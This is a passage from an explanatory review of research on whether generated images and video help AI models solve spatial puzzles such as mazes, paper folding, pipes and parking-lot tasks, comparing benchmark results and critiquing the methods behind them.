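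With a single candidate map per request, the score was no better than the 54.5% Gemini reached with the generator disabled. The generator gave a measurable benefit on this task only when a model selected among ten maps. Some of Qwen's gain may also come from having Gemini, a stronger model, make the selection.

Ten candidates use more computation, so Singhi and colleagues gave the baselines a similar advantage by taking a majority vote over 20 answers:

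| Method on two-view questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, one answer | 49.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% |
| No tools, 20 votes | 53.7% | 38.0% | 44.7% |
| Visual Sketchpad, one answer | 55.7% | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| Visual Sketchpad, 20 votes | 57.3% | 36.7% | 48.7% |
| ReImagin, best of ten pictures | 59.0% | 43.7% | 48.0% |

Voting cut ReImagin's lead over Visual Sketchpad to less than two points with Gemini and removed it with Qwen, but it did not help Visual Sketchpad with GPT-5. Voting was not tested on path tracing, where the generator made the largest difference. Averaged over all six tasks, ReImagin cost $0.16 per problem, about 16 times the $0.01 for an answer without tools.

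### How often the pictures were right

Singhi and colleagues audited 120 images, about 20 from each of the six tasks, and found that 75% were faithful. The system answered correctly in 87% of cases with a faithful image and 43% of cases with an unfaithful one. Some errors came from the generator, which in one case drew a motorcycle's path at right angles to the direction the motorcycle was facing. Others came from the language model misinterpreting the image, as when the generator drew a car's path correctly but the language model named the wrong object as the one the car would hit.

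These figures make it possible to try the break-even rule on measured data. Gemini's average accuracy with no tools was 61.8% on the five tasks scored by accuracy. If that is also roughly its accuracy on the audited problems, pictures pay when the faithful share is above

(61.8 − 43) / (87 − 43) ≈ 43%

The measured 75% is well above this, and would still be above it even if the 43% were off by ten points or more. An error that large is possible because only about 30 of the images were unfaithful. The comparison pools very different tasks, though, and Gemini already answers 92% of the depth questions correctly without a picture.

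Singhi and colleagues point out that the link between faithful pictures and correct answers may not be entirely causal. A crowded scene can be hard both to draw and to reason about, so the gap between 87% and 43% may overstate the harm a wrong picture does.

The margin would also shrink quickly over several steps. If errors were independent and the other figures stayed the same, 42% of three-picture chains would be faithful, slightly below break-even. ReImagin produced only 1.2 images per problem on average, because most of its tasks need one transformation of the input. Its success therefore provides little evidence about problems in which each move changes the board.

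Newer systems may lose less accuracy over longer chains. *WorldCast* (Yan, Li et al., 2026) tested how well generators draw the successive stages of a process, such as folding a towel. On 195 cases with four stages, Nano Banana Pro's accuracy fell from 67.7% on the first picture to 48.7% on the last. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the prompts, accuracy was higher and fell less, from 82.6% to 76.4%.

Letting an agent inspect and revise its pictures also helped, raising the score of Nano Banana Pro with GPT-6 Astra from 61.2 to 72.5 on Yan and colleagues' overall scale of 0 to 100. Having the agent first build a simulation or other visual guide in code brought the score to 72.9, and a single run sometimes took more than an hour. A program that simulates the process may already contain the answer to a puzzle, in which case the picture adds little.

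### MindTopo: recognising and planning

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MindTopo*, tested generators on problems closer to the parking lot. Their benchmark covers topology, the properties of a shape that survive bending and stretching, such as whether two points are connected or a rope is knotted. In recognition tasks, the model answers one question about a scene. In planning tasks, the model chooses one action at a time, a program carries it out, and the model sees the new state.

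Ge and colleagues gave three language models, which they call planners, access to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 on six of the tasks:

- **Knots:** recognise whether loops are knotted or linked.
- **Sheep:** work out which sheep can escape through gaps in the fences, or how many.
- **2D Maze:** find which points are connected, or which walls to remove to connect them.
- **Untangle:** move the ends of ropes until none of them cross.
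- **One Stroke:** draw a single line across a grid so that it separates cells of different colours.
- **Pipe:** rotate pieces until every pipe connects to the source.

Knots, Sheep and 2D Maze are recognition tasks, and the others are planning tasks. A planner could use the generator to make up to ten images per problem showing what it predicted would happen next. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without and with the generator.

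| Task | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.4-mini | InternVL3.5-241B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knots | 26.0 → 57.1% | 25.7 → 60.0% | 42.9 → 56.2% |
| Sheep | 30.3 → 68.6% | 19.0 → 57.1% | 17.1 → 30.5% |
| 2D Maze | 22.2 → 61.9% | 15.2 → 12.4% | 15.2 → 13.3% |
| Untangle | 19.0 → 24.8% | 23.8 → 6.7% | 3.8 → 0.0% |
| One Stroke | 2.9 → 0.0% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 0.0 → 0.0% |
| Pipe | 29.5 → 20.0% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 0.0 → 0.0% |

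The recognition gains look large, but GPT-5.6-Luna's probably come from comparing scores on different sets of problems. The scores with the generator come from 105 problems per task, and no whole number of correct answers out of 105 gives Luna's Sheep score of 30.33% without it. The choice of problems can change scores a lot. GPT-5.6-Sol, a related model, solved 33% of the mazes in MindTopo's main set and 89% of those in a larger, easier set. The other two planners did slightly worse on mazes with the generator, so Luna's 40-point gain on mazes may come mostly from easier problems.

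All three planners improved on Knots and Sheep, including the two whose scores appear to be comparable. Sheep is a weak test of vision because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 61% of a sample of its questions correctly with the image and 56% with only the text. Knots gives better evidence, but Ge and colleagues did not report a test with the generator disabled, so the extra turns may also have contributed to the improvement.

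On the planning tasks, scores improved in only one of the nine comparisons, fell in four, and stayed at zero in the other four. This may be partly because the program already shows the planner a correct picture of the board after every move. The planner does not need to draw the current state, so a generated picture can only help it look ahead to moves it has not made. How much the picture helps then depends on whether the generator applies the puzzle's rules correctly.

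Models also misread the board. Ge and colleagues classified 90% of the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro and InternVL3.5 made on Pipe as errors of perception, such as mistaking the end of a pipe for a straight piece. A model that describes the board wrongly to the image generator will probably get a wrong picture back. Better perception may not be enough. When given an exact symbolic description instead of the image, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 13% to 47% on Swap, a task about rearranging blocks, but still solved no Pipe or One Stroke problems.

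Generated video did not consistently improve planning. Ge and colleagues showed planners one video per problem, made by Wan 2.2, Seedance 2.0 Mini or Veo 3.1 Lite. GPT-5.6-Luna's score on Pipe fell from 29.5% to between 5.7% and 9.5%, and it solved no One Stroke problems. Its score on Untangle rose from 19.0% to between 24.8% and 27.6%. InternVL3.5 rose from 3.8% to 27.6% on Untangle with Seedance but stayed near 5% with the other two generators. In a separate frame-by-frame check, no video obeyed the rules throughout.

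### Better planners without a generator

MindTopo's main ranking covers 13 language models that work without an image generator. The best three on planning were all from OpenAI:

| Model | Recognition average | Planning average | Pipe | One Stroke | Untangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 49.8% | 54.7% | 70.7% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.3% | 19.8% | 11.0% | 9.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.6% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |

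Without generating any pictures, GPT-6 Astra solved most of the problems in Pipe and One Stroke, the two tasks on which GPT-Image-2 helped none of the planners. It scored 42 points higher than GPT-5.5 on average, a far larger improvement than any planning gain from adding a generator. This comparison is between different models on different sets of problems, so it cannot show how GPT-6 Astra would do with a generator, but it does show that a language model can get much better at these puzzles without one.

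GPT-6 Astra solved 81.9% of the planning problems on MindTopo's easy level, where people solved 99.9%, and 17.7% on the hard level. Its weakest planning task was Untangle, the only one on which generated pictures or video helped any of the planners. Untangle would therefore be a natural task for testing GPT-6 Astra with a generator.

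## Solving the problem entirely in generated video or images

In MindTopo, a language model used the generators' pictures to choose the moves. A generator can also attempt the whole puzzle, as the video models did with the parking lot, so that its video or image is the answer.

### From a first frame to a list of moves

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested Google's Veo 3 on mazes. The model receives the first frame of the video, a picture of a maze with a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal. The prompt tells it to slide the red circle along the white path to the green one without entering the black walls, and to keep the maze and the camera still. Veo 3 then generates an eight-second clip of 192 frames, called a rollout.

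A program locates the red circle in every frame and joins the positions into a path. The attempt succeeds if the path reaches the goal without an illegal move, such as jumping over a wall, and the green circle stays in place.

Scores depend on how many attempts the model gets. Wiedemer and colleagues report pass@10, the share of mazes that Veo solves at least once in ten clips. For tasks whose answer can appear in a single frame, they score both the best frame and the last one, because Veo often keeps animating after it has finished the task.

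### The claim that video models reason

Wiedemer and colleagues argued that Veo 3 is a zero-shot reasoner, meaning that it can solve problems it wasn't specifically trained on. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they assessed informally and seven that they scored. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes within ten attempts (pass@10), compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier. The researchers compared the sequence of frames to the written steps in a chain of thought and called it a chain of frames.

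If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that succeeded in one clip out of seven would reach a pass@10 of 78%, so that score does not mean that most clips are right. The true success rate per clip could be higher, because some mazes are easier than others, but someone still has to pick out the successful clip.

Veo 3's results against other models were mixed. Nano Banana, an image model that drew the route as a line, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes typed out as characters, worse on 9 × 9 mazes, and poorly when it had to read the maze from an image. On puzzles that ask how an object was rotated or reflected, Veo 3 scored below chance, and a majority vote over more clips lowered its score further, so its errors were systematic. Results also depended heavily on wording, with the best and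 worst of ten prompts differing by 40 to 64 percentage points on a task about completing symmetrical patterns.

Two months later, *Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's video model Sora-2 with language models on a wider set of problems. These included "eyeballing" puzzles, which test geometric judgement, and ARC-AGI-2, which requires inferring the rule behind a few example grids. In one eyeballing puzzle, the model extends a ray of light as it reflects and marks the point it will hit.

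| Task | Sora-2 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeballing puzzles | 40.2% | 29.7% | 26.5% | 35.1% |
| Mazes | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Symmetry patterns | 81.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 80.1% |
| Gradient patterns | 51.9% | 66.7% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Average, all visual tasks | 40.4% | 42.6% | 41.3% | 43.8% |

Sora-2 leads on problems where the answer is a line or a mark, but its lead over Claude depends on the scoring method. It scores 40.2% by majority vote over frames sampled throughout the clip and 33.4% when only the last frame counts.

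Sora-2 also gave the right spoken answer to 98.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems. But when Tong and colleagues examined 115 text-based problems that it had answered correctly, only 14% of the written solutions in the videos were fully correct, and 43% were unreadable or wrong. They suspected that the correct answers came from the prompt rewriter, a language model that expands the user's instruction before the video model receives it. Sora-2's rewriter cannot be switched off, so they tested Alibaba's Wan 2.5, which allows this. Its final frames showed the right answer to 78.4% of the maths problems with the rewriter on and to none with it off.

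Veo also has a rewriter, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that it probably supplied the answers to their Sudoku puzzles. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve their mazes from the image alone, which makes it less likely that a language model had solved the mazes in advance.

Later tests were less favourable. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) scored models separately on preserving the maze and following the rules. On Sokoban-style puzzles, Veo 3.1 Pro got the highest score for preserving the maze (95.8), but four of the other five proprietary models followed the rules better. According to a summary in *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Veo 3 handled short-range coherence and local motion on MME-CoF, a benchmark of twelve kinds of reasoning, but failed at long causal chains, strict geometry and abstract logic. On the parking lot task, Veo 3.1 did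 no better than chance and cost $3.20 per puzzle.

### A solved last frame and an illegal route

In MindTopo, Ge and colleagues measured how often generated videos that end with a solved puzzle reach the solution legally. Six video generators each produced 105 rollouts for each of three puzzles, Pipe, One Stroke and Untangle, for a total of 1,890. A rollout achieves final-state success if its last frame shows a solved puzzle. It is process-valid if, in addition, every checked frame shows a legal state and every pair of neighbouring sampled frames shows a legal move.

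An automatic verifier takes 41 evenly spaced frames from each clip and converts them into puzzle states. It runs static checks on four of these states, for example whether the pipe colours match the connections, and dynamic checks on all 40 neighbouring pairs, for example whether each piece only rotated. The table gives the final-state success rate.

| Generator | Pipe | Untangle | One Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
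| LTX-2.3 | 3.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |
| LTX-2.5 | 35.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | 5.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Wan 2.2 | 13.3% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 19.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Seedance 2.5 | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

The process-valid rate was zero for every generator on every task.

The results for Pipe show that a video can end on a solved board without following the puzzle's rules. The only legal move is to rotate a piece by 90 degrees. LTX-2.5 ended on a solved board in 35.2% of its clips, but the pieces kept their types throughout in only 1% of clips, and no clip had only legal rotations. A generator can turn a straight pipe into a bend, or redraw several pieces at once, and finish with a connected network that no series of rotations could produce. Its training rewards footage that looks plausible and fits the prompt, which describes a solved puzzle, but nothing in the generator enforces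 the rules at each step.

Process validity is a demanding standard. A generator that got each of 40 transitions right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a fully valid sequence in only 67% of clips. At 95%, it would do so in 13%. But these generators made more than occasional errors. None passed all the static checks, which cover only four frames, in more than 9.5% of its clips on any task. People who examined 119 Wan 2.2 videos found illegal changes in 116. Verifier error is also unlikely to explain the low scores, since the verifier matched human judgement on all 180 clips in a separate audit, although that audit covered only two of the six generators.

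A picture of a solved state doesn't list the actions needed to reach it on the real board. In the parking lot, a last frame with the red car outside the exit does not show that cars B and C had to move first. In Pipe, though, an accurate last frame would be enough, because comparing each piece with its starting orientation gives the rotations. If the generator has swapped one piece for another, the comparison gives an impossible instruction.

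### When the route takes shape

Video models of the kind tested here start from noise and refine all the frames of a clip together, so the route does not have to emerge frame by frame. *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) examines when in this process the route becomes fixed.

Like SenseNova-U1, these models train on blends of clean data and noise, though here t runs the other way, from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the clean video). For a blend xₜ, the model predicts the velocity v, which is the noise minus the clean video. Subtracting t·v from the blend therefore gives an estimate of the finished video at any step:

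x̂₀ = xₜ − t·v

Newman and colleagues decoded this estimate throughout generation, which gave them blurry previews of the clip. Most of their mazes come from Frozen Lake, in which an elf crosses a grid to reach a gift without stepping into a lake. For each preview, they counted how many pixels changed in each cell over the clip, which shows where the elf went. They then measured how similar this map was to the finished video's map.

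On 163 mazes of 4 × 4 cells, the maps from Alibaba's Wan2.2-14B were 93% similar to the final ones after 5 of the 40 denoising steps, and almost identical after 10. The remaining steps mainly sharpened the picture. When Newman and colleagues added noise back to partly finished clips, the new routes differed from the originals by at most 25%, compared with 68% for clips that started from different noise. The starting noise therefore largely determines the route, so refining a clip with a bad route wastes computation.

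Their method, Early Planning Beam Search, takes advantage of this. 400 steps are enough to generate ten complete clips, or to preview 73 clips for five steps each (365 steps) and use the remaining 35 to finish the most promising one. A simple program ranks the previews by how far the elf gets towards the gift and how long it spends on forbidden cells.

The method does not help when no single clip contains a full solution. Wan solved most mazes with routes of up to nine steps, even on large grids, but fewer than 10% of those with routes of 13 or more. On 8 × 8 mazes, success had a correlation of −0.81 with route length and almost none with the density of lakes. Wan could move the elf around obstacles, but the clips seemed too short for it to finish long routes. Newman and colleagues therefore chained clips together, using the last frame of a legal partial route as the first frame of the next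 clip.

In the table, a maze counts as solved if either of the two highest-ranked clips succeeds.

| Method, with Wan2.2-14B | Denoising steps | 4 × 4 | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete clips only | 400 | 86.8% | 43.6% | 22.1% | 9.9% |
| Early screening | 400 | 98.7% | 55.1% | 33.8% | 19.7% |
| Early screening and chaining | up to 1,200 | 98.7% | 88.5% | 46.8% | 22.5% |

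On mazes with routes of 10 to 13 steps, accuracy rose from 7% with complete clips to 16% with early screening, and to 67% when chaining was added. Chaining could use three times as much computation, so only the gain from 7% to 16% comes from using the same amount of computation better. The ranking program also needs the positions of the elf, the gift and the lakes, and a program with that information could find the route by ordinary search. The result is therefore evidence of what the video model can do, but the method is not a practical way to solve mazes.

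Wan's failures on hard mazes resemble those in MindTopo. In one clip, the gift jumps from the far corner to a cell beside the elf. In another, a second elf appears near the gift and reaches it, while the first doesn't move. Both clips end with an elf at a gift, as the prompt asked. Newman and colleagues reject clips in which the gift moves, so their criterion is stricter than checking only the final state. However, it covers only the elf's route and the goal, while the MindTopo verifier checks the whole board.

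### Drawing the whole solution in one image

A single image can show a plan if the model draws the route as well as the end state. In *DiffThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to turn a picture of a problem into a picture of its solution. For a maze, the solution picture contains a line from start to goal, which a program converts into moves. For Sudoku, the solution picture is the completed grid. They trained a separate model for each type of problem on 30,000 examples, and fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-VL-32B on the same data to answer in text.

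| Problem | Qwen3-VL-32B, fine-tuned | DiffThinker |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 8 × 8 | 91% | 100% |
| Maze, 16 × 16 | 57% | 97% |
| Maze, 32 × 32 | 3% | 56% |
| Shortest tour of 18 cities | 52% | 58% |
| Sudoku with 35 digits given | 2% | 57% |
| Jigsaw, 4 × 4 pieces | 28% | 80% |
| Average, seven tasks | 62.9% | 87.4% |

This comparison is stronger evidence for image generation than the tests of ready-made models, because both systems had the same training data. Qwen-Image-Edit averaged only 4.0% before that training, so the ability comes from the training. With 100,000 training examples instead of 30,000, DiffThinker's accuracy on the largest mazes rose above 90%.

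He and colleagues limited the comparison to problems whose solution pictures a program can read easily, mainly ones on grids, and DiffThinker does not have to handle any other kind of question. The fine-tuned language model took 1.4 seconds per answer on one of the maze-like tasks, so it probably wrote little or no reasoning before answering. The results show that an image model can learn to compute these solutions, but not how it would compare with a language model that reasons at length.

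Previews of unfinished images show several faint routes in the first step, which fade until one remains. He et al. see this as parallel reasoning, in which the model explores several candidates at once and discards those that fail. The training objective may be a simpler explanation. It is a squared error, and the best prediction under squared error is an average of all the pictures that could still result. Early previews should therefore look like several overlaid routes, whether or not the model is comparing them.

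He and colleagues also built a video version, which moves a ball through the maze. On 8 × 8 mazes, it was less accurate than the image version, took more resources to train and needed 2.0 seconds per answer instead of 1.1. The video model had 5 billion parameters and the image model had 20 billion, so part of the accuracy gap may come from size.

### What is easy to draw and what has to be worked out

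*Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines which questions are suited to being answered with an image, using SpatialGen-Bench, a set of 470 questions in 14 subtasks. Language models and image models get the same questions and the same scoring. Language models answer in text, while image models draw their answers in a fixed format, such as a marked object, a depth map or a path. In most tasks, a program then converts the drawing into the form that the original scoring rule expects.

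| Level | Example | GPT-5.4, in text | GPT Image 2, in pixels | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which point is closer? | 74.6 | 69.6 | 97.4 |
| Understanding | Is this relation between objects true? | 44.3 | 47.1 | 85.7 |
| Reasoning | Will this object fit? | 56.6 | 41.8 | 77.9 |
| Interaction | Where can a hand take hold? | 69.7 | 56.8 | 87.6 |
| Overall | | 61.0 | 54.5 | 87.8 |

Averaged over all the models tested, pixel answers scored 18.9 points higher than text answers on relative depth and 6.7 points higher on judging relations between objects, where the answer can be drawn as a depth map or a set of marks. Text answers scored 17.6 points higher on the reasoning questions, where a model has to combine several relations, predict a change or test a fit before it can draw anything. When image models failed, they usually drew the wrong answer clearly, and 88% of the incorrect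 responses were readable and in the required format.

The two kinds of model also succeed on partly different questions. GPT Image 2 solved 71 of the 192 questions that GPT-5.4 missed, and GPT-5.4 solved 96 that GPT Image 2 missed. Guessing explains some of this, and the two models differ in more than how they answer. SenseNova-Vision allows a closer comparison because it can answer in images or text. It scored 50 points higher on depth when it drew its answers, but it scored lower overall, with 32.7 in images and 46.8 in text.

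### Where the answer comes from

GPT Image 2 may not have reasoned entirely through images either, since OpenAI's image tool has a language model revise the prompt before generating the image. Chu and colleagues tested how much image and video generators can work out without such help. They printed questions on a picture of a card with an empty answer box and told the generator to complete the task on the card. The six kinds of question range from copying a string to arithmetic and general knowledge.

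For generators that use a prompt rewriter, they also ran a version with the rewriter on and another in which they deleted only the answer from the rewritten prompt:

| Generator | Rewritten prompt | Rewritten prompt without the answer | Card only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 (video) | 98.3% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 86.0% | 0% | 0% |
| FLUX.3-klein | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 20.4% | 0% | 0% |

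Unified models can reason in text before they draw. SenseNova's accuracy rose from 18.7% to 96.0% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Its picture was correct for 99% of the questions where the written reasoning contained the answer, and for 10% of the others. BAGEL's scores are weaker evidence about its reasoning, because it filled in the box correctly only 13.3% of the time even when the prompt contained the answer.

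The generators might score zero on the card alone only because they did not recognise the printed question as an instruction. To address this, Chu and colleagues fine-tuned four image models to fill in the box. The fine-tuned models could read and write on the card, copying strings with 80% to 93% accuracy, but they stayed at 0% to 2% on arithmetic and factual questions, even on the examples they had trained on.

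These tests use questions that a language model can answer easily, so they don't show that every visual solution comes from a text module. In the Frozen Lake mazes, Wan's route varied with the starting noise, which a written answer in the prompt would not explain.

To test whether pixels themselves are the obstacle, Chu and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 7.6 to 458 million parameters and no text input. The question is part of a picture, usually 192 by 192 pixels, and the model generates a new version of the picture. In direct answering, it immediately generates the version with the answer. In frame-by-frame reasoning, it adds one step at a time, and each new picture is the only input for the next, so the model has no other memory. The process ends when the model writes something in the answer area.

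The tasks include word problems, following one of several crossing curves while adding up the numbers along it, and a calculation that ends with painting a region. These are the results on unseen problems for models with 130 million parameters:

| Task | Direct answer | Direct answer, four times the training | Frame by frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 33.2% | not stated | 88.3% |
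| Word problems | 1.2% | not stated | 78.6% |
| Trace a curve and sum | 17.0% | 17.2% | 49.2% |
| Calculate and paint | 29.2% | 31.1% | 98.1% |

With equal training, frame-by-frame reasoning beat direct answering on all six tasks, and it still won on four of them when direct answering had four times as much training. So an image generator can benefit from its own intermediate pictures when it is trained to use them. The experiment compares drawn steps only with no steps, so it does not show whether drawn steps are better than written ones. In the text tasks, the pictures consist mostly of writing.

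The advantage of frame-by-frame generation over direct answering grew with model size. On word problems, frame-by-frame accuracy was 3.7% with 7.6 million parameters and 47.8% with 33 million, while direct answering stayed near 1%. On three text tasks, the share of next frames with a wrong character fell from 17.4% in the smallest model to 3.7% in the largest. If errors were independent, a four-frame chain would be error-free 47% of the time at the higher rate and 86% at the lower one.

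Chu and colleagues raised accuracy further with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own chains of frames and earns a reward when the final answer is right. On word problems, this raised a 130-million-parameter model's accuracy from 23.7% to 84.6%, while further training on worked examples with the same amount of computation reached at most 39.0%. On arithmetic expressions, the model also learned to take smaller steps, using 4.01 frames on average instead of 3.36.

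## Fine-tuning experiments that compare text and visual reasoning

The models that Chu and colleagues built from scratch gained from intermediate pictures after training on solutions drawn frame by frame. Ready-made unified models have had little practice of this kind. Many images come with captions and many worked solutions exist in text, but few solutions include a useful picture as a step. When Wu and colleagues published their experiments in January 2026, they knew of no open model optimized for reasoning that interleaves text and pictures. In *ThinkMorph*, Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025) had to add two marker tokens to BAGEL before the model could switch between text and pictures within an answer. Tests of ready-made models may therefore understate how much drawing can help.

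*Zebra-CoT* (2025) is a large dataset of solutions that interleave text and images, and it could supply some of this practice. Gu and colleagues object that the paper did little to examine the quality of the solutions or whether training on them helps with other kinds of problem.

Training on a puzzle makes a model better at it, with or without pictures. To isolate the effect of pictures, experimenters take one set of problems and write the solution to each problem in several forms. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each form and test all the copies on new problems. If the solutions are equally good in every form, differences in accuracy come from the form.

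### One folding problem, three kinds of solution

Wu and colleagues ran this comparison with BAGEL, which has seven billion parameters, on seven tasks that they call VisWorld-Eval:

- **Paper folding:** count the holes in a sheet after unfolding it.
- **Object manipulation:** follow instructions that add, remove or change blocks in a scene, then answer a question about the result.
- **Ball tracking:** work out which numbered hole a bouncing ball will enter.
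- **Maze:** find the route through a 5 × 5 maze.
- **Sokoban:** push a box onto a target.
- **Cube views:** look at a stack of coloured cubes from three sides and count the cubes of one colour visible from a fourth.
- **Rooms:** work out from several photographs where things are in relation to each other or to the camera.

Each solution takes up to three forms, which differ in how they keep track of the state. One of Wu and colleagues' folding examples shows the difference. After two folds, a 3 × 3 sheet is a single column, with a triangular hole pointing right in its middle square and one pointing left in its bottom square. Undoing the last fold opens a second column, where each triangle's mirror image points the other way. Undoing the first fold opens a third column, which mirrors the second. The triangles now point right, left, right in the middle row and left, right, left in the bottom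 row, so three point left.

In the paper-folding task, solutions with visual tracking include a picture of the sheet after each unfolding. Solutions with verbal tracking instead include two text grids, one marking paper and holes and the other naming the shape of each hole. Solutions with implicit tracking explain the unfolding but never write out the state. In mazes and Sokoban, the implicit version has a placeholder wherever the verbal version has coordinates.

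Wu and colleagues generated most of the solutions from fixed templates and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them in more natural language. They then fine-tuned BAGEL on each form for 4,000 steps. The training loss is the sum of a loss for predicting the next word and a loss for predicting the direction from noise to the clean picture, with the picture loss weighted ten times as heavily.

### Gains on folding, balls, blocks and cubes

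The copies trained with pictures were more accurate than the copies trained with text on paper folding, object manipulation, ball tracking and cube views, according to Wu and colleagues' project page. The best ready-made model is the highest scorer among Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, o3 and ByteDance's Seed 1.8, which all answered without drawing.

| Task | Training examples | BAGEL, untrained | BAGEL, trained with pictures | Best ready-made model |
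|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | 2,357 | 11.2% | 39.2% | 27.0% |
| Object manipulation | 2,000 | 31.6% | 66.6% | 75.4% |
| Ball tracking | 2,254 | 19.4% | 57.6% | 55.3% |
| Cube views | 2,500 | 26.8% | 76.8% | 53.3% |
| Rooms | 10,661 | 27.2% | 38.4% | 49.6% |
| Maze | 8,448 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 83.9% |
| Sokoban | 7,715 | 0.2% | 39.3% | 99.3% |

The gain from training combines the effects of pictures and practice. Comparing the picture-trained model with the text-trained copies separates these effects. According to a third-party summary of the paper, whose scores for the picture-trained model match those above, BAGEL scored 27.4% on paper folding with verbal tracking and 21.1% with implicit tracking. It scored 60.2% on cube views with text and 40.0% on object manipulation with implicit tracking.

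If those figures are right, training with text accounts for 16 of the 28 points gained on paper folding and two thirds of the gain on cube views, and pictures account for the rest. Pictures account for most of the gain only on object manipulation, about 27 of 35 points, where the text-trained model had no written record of the state to work with.

The folding and cube tests have 480 problems each, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for gaps of 12 and 17 points.

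The result for rooms is weaker. Wu and colleagues compare visual tracking with implicit tracking on six types of question:

| Question about the relation between | Implicit tracking | Visual tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and object | 46.5% | 60.9% |
| Camera and region | 37.3% | 54.4% |
| Two camera positions | 33.1% | 29.6% |
| Two objects | 31.2% | 29.5% |
| Two regions | 31.8% | 31.6% |
| Object and region | 29.1% | 25.8% |
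| All | 34.8% | 38.4% |

Pictures helped on the two types of question that ask where something is relative to the camera. The trained model answers these by drawing the room as it would look after a turn to the left or right and checking whether the object comes into view. On the other four types it did no better or slightly worse, although the differences are small given that each test has only about 90 questions. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to blurred or corrupted views and to the model's poor grasp of directions in the text that follows them.

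### Less data for folding

Wu and colleagues predicted that folds take less fine-tuning to learn in pictures than in words. To test this, they retrained the model on random subsets of 500 and 1,000 folding examples. The model trained with pictures did about as well as one trained with verbal tracking on more than four times as many examples. Given the subset sizes, the comparison must be between 500 examples with pictures and the full 2,357 with text.

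The finding fits the idea that the model had already learned something about folding from images. In one example, BAGEL describes a reflection incorrectly in text, but the picture it draws next is correct.

Another possible explanation is that text grids need more training data because they are an awkward format. The hardest puzzles, which make up the main test, use sheets of 8 × 8 squares, folded four times. Writing out one state takes two grids with 64 entries each, and the model first has to transfer the folded sheet from the image to the grids. A short list of the holes and their positions might have worked better, but Wu and colleagues did not compare different ways of writing the state.

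### How faithful the imagined views were

For cube views, Wu and colleagues also checked the intermediate states by comparing the outline of the stack in each view the model drew or wrote with the outline in the true view, ignoring colours. More than half of the drawn views were correct at every stack size. The written views, which were grids of characters, were correct far less often, and their accuracy fell to near zero.

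The picture-trained model also gave more correct answers at every stack size. On stacks of size six, larger than any in its training data, its advantage was still about ten points.

The fidelity gap needs two qualifications. A program checked the written views by exact text match, whereas Gemini 3 Pro judged the drawn views by comparing images, and it may accept small errors that an exact match would reject. Also, about half of the problems require the view opposite one the model can already see, so the correct outline is just its mirror image. A model that could only mirror pictures would score about 50%.

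The failure of the written views is still surprising, because mirroring a grid of characters only requires reversing each row. The model may have trouble reading the cubes off the image, as Qwen3.6-Plus did with the walls of Zhu and colleagues' mazes. Even so, the text-trained model apparently chose the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Either its mistakes often left the count of coloured cubes unchanged, or its answers did not depend much on the grids it wrote.

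### Mazes and the position inside the model

Pictures did not notably help on mazes or Sokoban, and implicit tracking was slightly ahead on mazes. Wu and colleagues explain that the state of these puzzles is only one or two pairs of coordinates, which text can handle. Their theory also predicts no gain on mazes.

Wu and colleagues suspected that BAGEL tracks its position implicitly by keeping it in its hidden states, the internal vectors that each layer passes to the next. They tested this with a probe, a small network trained to read a particular fact from another model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds on examples outside its training set, the hidden states contain the fact in some form.

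They ran maze solutions through BAGEL with every coordinate replaced by a placeholder, and took the hidden state at each placeholder from every layer. A two-layer probe then had to name the row and the column of the missing position. Each has five possible values, so guessing gives 20%. They trained the probe on 80% of the examples, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for three versions of BAGEL:

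- With random weights, the probe did no better than guessing.
- With BAGEL's ordinary pretrained weights, it did clearly better. Accuracy rose from the early layers to the middle ones and fell again towards the last.
- With weights fine-tuned on implicit solutions, it was almost perfect, although the training text never gave a coordinate.

The random-weights test checks whether the probe is working out the answer itself, as a powerful probe sometimes can. The probe could not do so from random features, so the pretrained model must have contributed something. The experiment does not establish that BAGEL uses the encoded position to choose its moves. Showing that would require changing the encoded position and seeing whether the next move changes with it. Wu and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary.

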